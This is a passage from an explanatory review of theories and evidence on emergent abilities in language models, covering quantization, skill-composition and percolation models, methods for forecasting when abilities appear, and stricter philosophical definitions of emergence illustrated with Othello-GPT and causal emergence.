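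Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string added up to an odd or even number. Small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works on data with the right structure, but the researchers had built that structure into the problem.

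They then measured the loss of Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one unit. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

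To look for the units themselves, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they calculated the gradient, which is how its loss responds to a small change in each parameter. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming these rely on the same part of the network. One group contained numbers that continued a sequence. If the groups are units, their sizes should follow the same power law as the units' frequencies. The researchers expected an exponent of −1.08, based on how quickly Pythia's loss fell with model size. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

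This test is easy to pass. The scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which includes a floor on the loss, has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. That would imply an exponent of −1.34 for the units, which fits the measurement slightly better than the value the researchers expected.

The relation between the two scaling exponents is another check on the quantization model. Given an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, the model predicts 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, for data, whereas the Chinchilla value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too low an exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for parameters and steps are equal. In a single pass through the data, steps and data grow together, so the Domino model would give 0.34 for data, which is too high.

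The original quantization model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, although larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines them in one law, where both limit the number of units a model can learn. The quantization model doesn't determine how to combine them, so the formula is a plausible interpolation rather than a derivation.

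Theories other than the quantization model also predict a smooth power law, so a power law alone is not evidence for separate units. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to unify the quantization model with one rival, in which a network gradually approximates data that vary in only a few underlying dimensions. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study that attributes scaling laws to superposition, the storage of many features in overlapping sets of numbers.

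### Tasks that need several skills

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent contributions that add up. Many tasks need several skills together, and a model that lacks any one of them fails.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this question in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained a model on four of the eight combinations and asked it for the rest. Around the 20th pass through the data, the model began to produce blue versions of shapes that were one property away from a training example. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle, which was two properties away. It had learned shape and size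 earlier, so colour was the bottleneck.

The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This score jumped, while a score that added the three results rose smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as for a product of token probabilities, but here multiplying suits the task because a picture must have every requested property, and a red triangle is wrong if someone asked for a blue one.

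In their simplified version, a model has a fixed chance p of learning each skill at every training step, and never forgets one. The probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the model has a 64% chance of having learned any one skill after 20 steps, but only a 1% chance of having learned all ten skills in a set. After 40 steps the chances are 87% and 25%, and after 80 steps they are 98% and 85%.

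Okawa and colleagues say that learning becomes much sharper as a task combines more skills, but this depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. By this formula, the chance of knowing one skill rises from 10% to 90% in about 43 steps. The same rise in the chance of knowing all ten comes later and takes about 58 steps. On the usual logarithmic axis, the rise for ten skills looks much steeper, because the number of training steps grows only about threefold during it, compared with 22-fold for one skill.

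The formula also assumes that the model learns each skill independently. Its assumption that the model never forgets is also doubtful, since new combinations overwrote existing knowledge in one fine-tuning experiment. An experiment with photographs of faces showed a broadly similar order of learning, with an exception that the researchers attributed to a gender imbalance in the data. They compare their models to laboratory animals and warn against applying the results directly to large models.

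### Combinations that the training text never contained

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how a language model could handle combinations of skills it has never seen. They treat each passage as requiring k skills, drawn at random from a long list. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of demonstrations.

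They assume that multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model understands a passage, and that the loss on these questions closely tracks the part of the pretraining loss above the floor.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. We can't conclude that it fails 10% of the time on every skill, because the mistakes might be concentrated on a few skills. But each passage also needs other, randomly chosen skills, so there is a limit to how concentrated the mistakes can be. Arora and Goyal find the limit by counting the ways to choose a set of passages and a set of skills with too many links between them. If the links are random, there is almost certainly no such choice when

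H(θ) < k·θ·D(αβ ‖ α)

Here θ is the share of passages with mistakes, H(θ) is the entropy of an event with that probability, and D measures how far apart the probabilities αβ and α are. (This α is not the exponent in the quantization model.) When the condition holds, for at least a share 1 − α of the skills, the share of passages with mistakes is no more than βθ.

If 10% of passages contain mistakes and each passage needs 8 skills, at least 80% of the skills have mistakes in no more than about 31% of the passages that need them. If each passage needs 16 skills, the limit falls to about 24%. So at the same loss, more complex text should lead to better skills.

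Suppose a larger model has half as much loss above the floor as a smaller one, and we join its test passages two at a time. The larger model makes a mistake on a joined passage about as often as the smaller model does on a single passage, and the 2k skills in a joined passage form k random pairs. The theorem's guarantee for the smaller model on single skills therefore also holds for the larger model on pairs of skills.

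Under the Chinchilla law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the loss above the floor. Each halving doubles the size of the skill sets that the guarantee covers, from single skills to pairs after one tenfold increase, sets of four after two and sets of eight after three. In this sense, competence on combinations grows faster than the loss falls. A list of 10,000 skills contains about 50 million pairs and about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sets of eight, far too many for any training text to cover.

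The total loss changes even less. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the law gives a loss of 1.86, of which 1.61 is the floor. Multiplying both by ten lowers the loss to 1.73, a drop of only 7%, although the part above the floor halves.

None of this predicts a jump, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". The theorem gives only a lower bound, so a model may have a skill long before the theorem can establish it. The proof also uses a weak sense of combination, in which the two skills in a pair may come from unrelated passages that happen to be adjacent, with no new question connecting them. A model can then succeed by using one skill after the other.

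The argument depends mostly on the assumption of random mixing, which is only roughly true of real text. A report on a chess match, for example, needs knowledge of chess from beginning to end. The theory allows for separate topics, but it can't predict how quickly the loss on each one will fall.

Arora and Goyal illustrate their idea with a chatbot's answers but don't test it systematically. *Skill-Mix* (2023) introduced an evaluation based on the idea, in which a model has to write a short text that illustrates several named skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, which was bad at illustrating two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. The researchers trained a new token for each form, using 300 examples that never included the other form. With both tokens in the prompt, the model did well on 50 requests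 for texts that illustrated both forms.

This is evidence that a real language model can combine skills it was trained on separately. But the two forms of argument may have appeared together in its pretraining text, and the prompts defined each one and gave an example. The experiment also used only one model, so it can't show how the ability to combine skills improves with scale.

### Links that join up

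*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) explains how a model might generalise from word pairs it has seen to pairs it hasn't. Suppose its training text mentions walking men, stoic men and walking lawyers. Men and lawyers both walk, so the model could infer that a lawyer can also be stoic. If only telephones ring in the text, nothing connects lawyers to ringing.

Picture a graph with E entities on one side and K properties on the other, and a link for every pair in the training text. Percolation is the formation of a large connected cluster as links accumulate. If each possible link is present with probability p, a property leads to about pE entities, and each of those leads to about pK further properties. The cluster keeps growing if p²EK is greater than 1, so the threshold is

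p_c ≈ 1/√(EK)

As in the random network, the cluster's share of the graph abruptly starts to rise at the threshold but doesn't jump. Lubana and colleagues propose that a model begins to generalise at this threshold.

They tested the idea on a Transformer trained on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes that share no entities or properties. Each class has 162,000 possible entity-property pairs, and a large cluster should begin to form once about 400 of them are linked at random.

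The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects went from almost zero to perfect. Its accuracy at choosing descriptive properties stayed only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing until roughly 10,000 steps, then rose steadily to 30–35%. Memorised pairs could explain at most 20%, so the model was generalising.

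Longer training exposes the model to more pairs, so the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √(EK). With four times as many properties, it should take twice as many steps. As predicted, the transitions for different numbers of properties lined up when the researchers divided the number of steps by √K. This confirms how the threshold moves, but not the predicted number of links.

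The theory was less accurate for unscrambling sentences, which is closer to the tasks that started the debate about emergent abilities. The number of steps before that ability appeared was proportional to K^1.5, so it took eight times as many steps with four times as many properties. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to almost 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent, though they suspect that the model was also learning other things the task needs.

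The artificial language also conveniently keeps its classes separate. In ordinary text, a cartoon about a walking telephone would link telephones to people. If any path were enough, that one link would make it acceptable to describe a telephone as stoic. A model of real language would have to weight common links more heavily than rare ones, which the simple threshold doesn't do.

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) applies the same mathematics to skills, linking two skills if they occur in the same text. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds a hierarchy in which advanced skills require simpler ones. In that theory, a model learns to combine skills after seeing enough texts where pairs of them occur together.

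### Telling the theories apart

| | Quantization | Composition | Percolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Room for rarer units | Lower loss, so competence on larger combinations | No prediction, because the theory concerns data |
| More data | The model meets rare units often enough to learn them | Lower loss, even if most combinations never appear | Generalisation starts once enough pairs have appeared |
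| Shape of progress on one task | A step if it needs one unit, gradual if it needs many | Gradual for Arora and Goyal; for Okawa and colleagues, a late rise that looks steep on a logarithmic axis | Flat, then a steady climb from a threshold |
| Toy data | 500 bit-string subtasks | Images of simple shapes | An artificial language |
| Real language models | Loss on single tokens in Pythia; rough estimate of unit frequencies | Combining named skills, but not the predicted effect of scale | Left to future work by Lubana and colleagues |

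The theories are partly compatible. Performance on a task that needs ten of Michaud's units would rise late, as in Okawa's formula, and a percolating cluster could be one of the structures a model learns suddenly.

Recent evidence about the order of learning doesn't distinguish between composition theories and the quantization model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study of language-model checkpoints by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which models learned component tasks before the tasks composed of them. Both theories predict this order. The quantization model predicts it because every use of a composite skill also uses its components, so the components are at least as common and a language model should learn them first.

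A better test would be to add training text that uses only a component, while keeping the number of composite examples fixed. The composite ability should then appear earlier if it was delayed because the model had not yet learned the component, but not if the model learns each unit according to that unit's own frequency.

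## Can the arrival of an ability be predicted?

Theories about separate units, composition and percolation explain how an ability could appear suddenly, but none of them gives the size at which a real language model will acquire a particular one. People who try to forecast abilities ask three different questions:

- What will a larger model score on a task that smaller models sometimes get right?
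- At what scale will an ability appear, if every existing model is still guessing?
- When will the ability appear during one particular training run?

Forecasters can estimate a larger model's score by extending the trend in existing models' scores. If all existing models score at chance, no trend is visible, and researchers have to create one.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, argue that small models often make progress that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to the same question until *r* of them (1 or 2) are right, then estimates the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts. They allow up to 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates near 1 in 100,000.

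They then extend the trend with Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact answers, P = exp(−c·N^(−α)), where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α·ln N

If P is the success rate and N is the model's size, ln(−ln P) plotted against ln N is a straight line. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model five times larger succeeds once in 1,000. The value of −ln P falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. Another fivefold increase in size should reduce it to 4.1, which is a success rate of 1.6%, and a further fivefold increase should raise the success rate to 8.3%. The first two models would probably both score zero on a test with 100 questions.

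Hu and colleagues trained two families of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest one:

| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), first family | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second family | 4.28% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second family | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
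| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji), second family | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

For these forecasts, the researchers fitted a separate curve to each question, because performance improves at different rates on easy and hard questions. For questions with too few successes, they also used the model's loss on the right answer. A single curve for the average success rate did worse on three of the four tests, with errors of 9% to 21% overall.

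The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best of four results and must be partly luck, since one or two successes per question give a noisy estimate. The estimate is also too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and stopping at the second gives 1.9%. This bias affects both the forecast and the measured rate, so it should partly cancel. A more important limitation is that the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide a small model's progress.

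Some abilities improved faster than the straight-line trend. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require following an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, improvement sped up as the models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to determine the shape of the curve.

Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps can't explain this acceleration. If success at every step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step eventually limits the model's success, so growth slows down. They suggest instead that a model contains two mechanisms for the same task. Suppose that over three fivefold increases in size, −ln P, where P is the success rate, goes 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 for one mechanism and 20, 10, 5, 2.5 for the other. The first mechanism works better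 in the two smallest models, and its trend implies a success rate of 0.6% for the largest. But the second mechanism has overtaken it by then, and the largest model succeeds 8% of the time. The two-mechanism curve fits the data better than a straight line, as a more flexible curve usually will. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the mechanisms inside the models, and they fitted these accelerating curves only after the fact.

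### When every existing model is guessing

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tries to forecast the scale at which an ability appears. A model may be too weak to learn a task from a few examples in a prompt but able to learn it from several hundred examples in extra training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more data it uses, the weaker those models can be. Snell and colleagues measure this shift and extrapolate back to the case with no fine-tuning.

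They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, and describe its score as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear and A is how steeply the score then rises. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E, and they model the change as

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to fit. Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.6 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, at 2.5 after 1,000 and at 2.4 after 250. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the threshold by 0.1. Three more cuts leave about four examples, as many as might fit in a prompt, so the forecast is that the ability will appear without fine-tuning at a loss of 2.1.

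They tested this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMLU, mathematical word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. Every forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss, and many were much closer. In some cases they could make the forecast from models trained with a quarter of the computation the ability needed.

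Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text needs about 3.4 times as much computation to lower its loss by 0.1. The largest permitted error, 0.1, is therefore nearly as big as the fourfold lead in computation. Snell and colleagues do give a probability distribution for the threshold, which peaks near the true value but has a fairly long tail.

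The four tests were also retrospective, since larger open models already had these abilities. To forecast a new ability, a researcher has to name it, build a test and collect hundreds of training examples. That is feasible for word problems but much harder for an ability nobody has thought of.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints from a single training run instead of separate models because models with the same pretraining loss tend to have similar abilities. Du and colleagues had found the same pattern in their models. If it held for all models, a developer could forecast a larger model's loss and infer its abilities from that.

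Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what the pattern depends on. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing the training text, the tokens, the architecture, the model's size or the training settings while matching the other main factors as far as they could. For each setup they related a model's loss on general text to its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions:

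L_answers ≈ K·(L_text − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the answers, and K and κ are constants.

Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection of text moved it slightly. Most other changes made little difference, including a switch from a Transformer to Mamba, which processes text without attention. But one group of models departed from the curve for its training text, possibly because those models used the same weights to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens.

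Two models with the same loss should have similar abilities if they learned from the same text. But developers usually change the training text between one generation of models and the next. A chart of ability against loss, based on models trained on the old text, may then be wrong for the new model even if the forecast of its loss is perfect.

Predicting loss on the answers also isn't enough to predict accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Mamba's loss followed the formula closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The smooth loss curve couldn't be used to predict when the model would start to choose the right option.

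Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They point out that it can hold even when nobody can predict what the abilities will be. It lets researchers compare two designs by their loss with little compute, provided the training text stays the same.

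In their own experiments, they forecast the loss itself. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale, they couldn't find a reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so an irregular trend among them may reflect poor tuning. Better tuning would not solve the separate problem of predicting a score from the loss.

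### How often does a simple formula fit?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that simple formulas fit only 39% of the time. They re-examined the results of Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained Transformers of several sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Each task counted as one case. A case counted as a close fit if the score was nearly a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

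score = a·exp(c·loss) + b

Eighteen of the 46 tasks met this description. In the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no clear trend, or showed a breakthrough that fitted an S-shaped curve better.

The 39% figure isn't the probability that a forecast will succeed. The researchers sorted curves by shape without stating a numerical cutoff for a close fit, so someone else might count a few tasks differently. The 46 tasks aren't a random sample of everything people want a model to do. Some S-shaped curves are easy to describe once complete but very hard to extend from their flat beginning.

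Their evidence that trends depend on the setup is more troubling for forecasters. They compared results on ten tasks that a second group, Magnusson and colleagues (2025), had also used. On a common-sense test, scores changed direction in one set of experiments and followed a clean trend in the other. The experiments differed in their models, prompts and number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A researcher with only those models might have concluded that the task was unpredictable.

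The relation between loss and ability also depends on the text used to measure loss. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared much better. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. This fits the finding that the relation between loss and ability depends on the training text.

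If no single formula fits every task, a program could learn the shapes of the score curves from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 144 runs with results for 66 tasks. It forecasts the rest of a new run's scores from the first 20% and from the probabilities the language model gives to individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas fitted to each task, even though the formulas were given the true future loss.

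The network also produces a range that should contain 80% of the results, and it contained 77.6%, which is good calibration on average. But the error could still be large on the few of the 66 tasks where an ability appears late, which matter most here. Berti and colleagues describe another approach, which uses scores on simpler proxy tasks to forecast performance on a harder one. They report that emergent abilities are harder to forecast this way than other abilities, though not impossible.

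### Forecasting an upper boundary

Most models in use are trained further after pretraining, and models with similar pretraining can end up with very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore forecasts how well the best models do for a given amount of pretraining computation. It uses six benchmarks and about 7,000 checkpoints, about 2,000 of them newly tested.

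For each benchmark, researchers fitted an S-shaped boundary that should lie above the scores of 98% of models at each level of computation. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the boundary was 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on following instructions. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025.

The main measure is coverage error, the share of new models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks: two on reasoning, one on graduate-level science and one on broad knowledge. The mathematics boundary kept rising, so too many new models exceeded it. The instruction-following boundary moved less.

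An error of 2 points is substantial for a boundary at 98%. If the error is −2, 4% of new models exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. If it is +2, the largest positive error possible, none do. The average absolute error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points for the S-shaped boundary and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Accounting for computation reduced the error, but the low error alone makes the forecast look more informative than it is.

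A boundary can help a developer judge whether a target is realistic. If hardly any model with a certain amount of pretraining has reached 70%, a developer whose plan depends on 70% needs some reason to expect an exception. But a particular model may score far below the boundary. The boundary also doesn't show how a larger model will perform, because Zhang and colleagues tested its forecasts from one period to the next only at levels of computation that both periods had in common.

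The boundary also reflects the training methods of its period. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated it for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in their data, and found that it rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. Longer pretraining may explain part of the rise, since this analysis held model size fixed but not computation. Either way, it would have been a serious mistake to treat the early boundary as a limit on what models of this size could do.

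### Forecasting the moment in one training run

In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to forecast when an ability will appear during training. He trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability was copying with induction heads, and the warning sign was the formation of the previous-token head that those heads depend on.

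The models began to copy well between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs with earlier warnings also tended to gain the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead. A rule can therefore have a high correlation even if it only detects a change already in progress.

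Howe's forecast was a real improvement on a simple guess, but the step he was predicting varied only modestly between runs. Always guessing step 6,525, the middle of the observed range, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's intervals were typically 300 steps wide, or 150 either side of the prediction, and they contained the true step in all 15 runs he had set aside.

Howe also checked for false alarms. He trained 15 models that couldn't learn to copy in the usual way, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the warning never went off. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for something other than copying. The warning went off in all 10 runs where the model couldn't learn to copy. A stricter rule, which also required a small improvement in copying, gave no false alarms in those runs.

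The original rule, fixed in advance, gave a correct forecast interval in all 10 new runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between warning and ability, so a fixed gap of 975 steps no longer worked. Howe replaced it with a ratio, placing the ability at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. The new rule succeeded in all five runs of a further test, but this is weak support, since a rule that worked only 60% of the time would still pass all five about 8% of the time.

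The study covers one ability, in very small models, with a precursor that earlier research had already identified. For most abilities, nobody knows which internal change to watch for. Howe found the same order of events in three families of public language models, but these have only one run per configuration, so he couldn't use them to test forecasts for individual seeds. He doesn't claim that the method works for the largest models. He registered his predictions in his own public repository, not with an independent body.

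### What experts disagree about

Experts also use their judgement to forecast abilities. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a survey about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. Experts gave a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best systems scored under 2% on the full benchmark when it came out in 2024, and GPT-5 later reached about 25%.

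Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, conclude that researchers can't reliably predict when specific abilities will appear. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden improvements are, and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help to predict them. Scaling laws don't make prediction reliable, because they describe patterns in past results and may not hold at scales that nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave real-world effects very uncertain.

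Their example of a sudden improvement is that models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. The improvement came from a new way of using the models, not a larger model. A forecast based on the old prompts could have been right about every future score with those prompts and still missed this improvement.

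## Do language models meet a stricter definition of emergence?

Forecasters usually use "emergence" to mean the appearance of an ability that smaller models lacked. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025; published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that researchers in other sciences use the word more strictly. Their standard, strict emergence, requires a reorganisation that makes a few higher-level variables enough to predict the system. For example, an engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and an economist can forecast a recession, imperfectly, without following every household.

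Under this definition, an ability can be emergent without being sudden or surprising, and a sudden jump in performance doesn't show that an ability is emergent. For example, a program may do nothing useful until someone adds its final control loop. Its performance then jumps, but the program is no easier to describe than before. Carroll and Parola also leave surprise out of their definitions, because it depends on the observer and because a property that looks impossible to derive may be one that nobody has derived yet.

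A curve of test scores can't establish emergence in the stricter sense. Researchers have to find higher-level variables inside the network and show that these variables predict the network's behaviour.

### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

| Condition | What it requires | Possible example in a neural network |
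|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More parts of the same kind produce a new organisation that has a shorter description | BERT's abrupt learning of syntax |
| Criticality | A rapid change in organisation as a control quantity varies | A change in the weights of an image network |
| Compression | The system builds a compressed representation and uses it | Othello-GPT's internal board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Units for abstract concepts in some Transformers |
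| Generalisation | Abilities learned on one task help with different tasks | Language models that extend the behaviour of physical systems forward in time |

As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues don't accept double descent as evidence of emergence, because simple linear regression can produce it too. But they cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image network, in which the statistical pattern of the weights also changed in kind at the peak of the error. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability, because the network's internal structure changed along with its performance.

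The paper doesn't make clear how many of the listed conditions a system must meet. It says "at least some" in one place and "one or more" in another, but it always requires a shorter description that still predicts. A model that generalised well through a huge, disorderly collection of separate mechanisms would meet the fifth condition but not this requirement.

The conditions are also stricter for a network than for a fluid. Fluid dynamics only has to help physicists predict how water behaves, but the compression condition requires the network itself to use the summary. This extra requirement is justified because a short rule such as "the output follows English grammar" predicts a lot about a language model but might do so only because the training text follows English grammar.

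### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues call a system "knowledge-out" if simple parts with simple interactions produce complex order. Quartz, for instance, generates a voltage when squeezed. Its silicon and oxygen atoms produce this effect collectively, though nobody designed or selected them to do so. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as an organism, an economy or a language model, much of the order comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually to fit a vast amount of text, so the order in its output may already have been in the text.

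They object to calling jumps in ability phase transitions partly because scale is unlike temperature. Temperature is a single quantity, and changing it doesn't add information to the water. Scale is plotted as a single quantity but stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a body of text, or both. They think the case for emergence becomes weaker the more information about the world language contains. If the training text contains enough worked sums and explanations of arithmetic, it may in effect have programmed the model to add.

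Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. One example Krakauer and colleagues give is a flock, in which each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. The example is convincing because scientists can name both the local mechanism and the global property. Krakauer and colleagues want scientists to be able to name both for language models too.

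They go further and say that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. But they count flocking as emergent even though evolution shaped the birds' rules over a very long time, so extensive adaptation can't disqualify a property by itself. The distinction is more useful as a warning about evidence. Impressive behaviour in a knowledge-in system may have come directly from the environment, so it is weak evidence of a new internal organisation.

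### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and capture lines of each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board.

They then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to work out whether each square was empty, black or white from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. The probes largely succeeded, which showed that the activations contained this information but not that Othello-GPT used it. To test whether it did, the researchers changed the activations until the probes' output matched a different board. The model's predicted moves mostly changed to suit the altered board.

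Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a much simpler probe could recover Othello-GPT's board if it labelled discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. Carroll and Parola distinguish "direct" emergence, where a simple procedure turns the detailed state into the summary, from "incompressible" emergence, where the procedure is very complicated. Because a simple probe can recover the board, this case is closer to the direct kind.

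The board is an excellent summary of an Othello game because the legal moves from any point on depend only on the board and whose turn it is, even when different orders of moves could have led there. Summarising the moves so far as a board and then updating it with the next move gives the same result as adding that move to the list and then summarising, so the board passes Carroll and Parola's test exactly. This result is about the game, however, and for the board to be an equally good summary of the network, Othello-GPT's predictions would also have to depend on earlier moves only through the board. Researchers can test this by giving the model two orders of moves that reach the same position and comparing its predictions.

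According to a 2024 analysis that Krakauer and colleagues cite, Othello-GPT had learned a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover some situations. If so, the summary may not be so clean, because a full description of the model would have to list the rules and could be much longer than a description of the board. Krakauer and colleagues also cite Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that good next-token prediction is an unreliable sign of an accurate world model.

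They conclude that we can't yet be certain Othello-GPT has a truly emergent capability. They call the evidence that the board representation causes the legal predictions weak, which seems too harsh, since changing the representation changed the predictions. The interventions do leave open how much else the model uses. There is little evidence that Othello-GPT meets the other conditions. The original claim didn't involve scaling, and predicting legal moves in a new game is the task the model was trained for, so success there isn't generalisation to a different task.

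### When a summary seems to carry more than the detail

A summary normally loses information. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that a summary can nevertheless give a stronger account of causes and effects. His measure, effective information, starts a system in each of its N states equally often and calculates how much the starting state reveals about the next one:

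EI = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log₂(N·pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pₖⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j, and terms with a probability of zero count as zero.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give an example with four states, which we can call A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C with equal probability. From D, it always stays at D. In the formula, A, B and C each contribute log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and D contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

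(3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we treat A, B and C as one state, the resulting summary has two states. Each always repeats, so each contributes log₂ 2 and the average is exactly 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of gain causal emergence. With 999 shuffling states instead of three, the detailed description carries only about 0.01 bits, while the summary still carries 1 bit.

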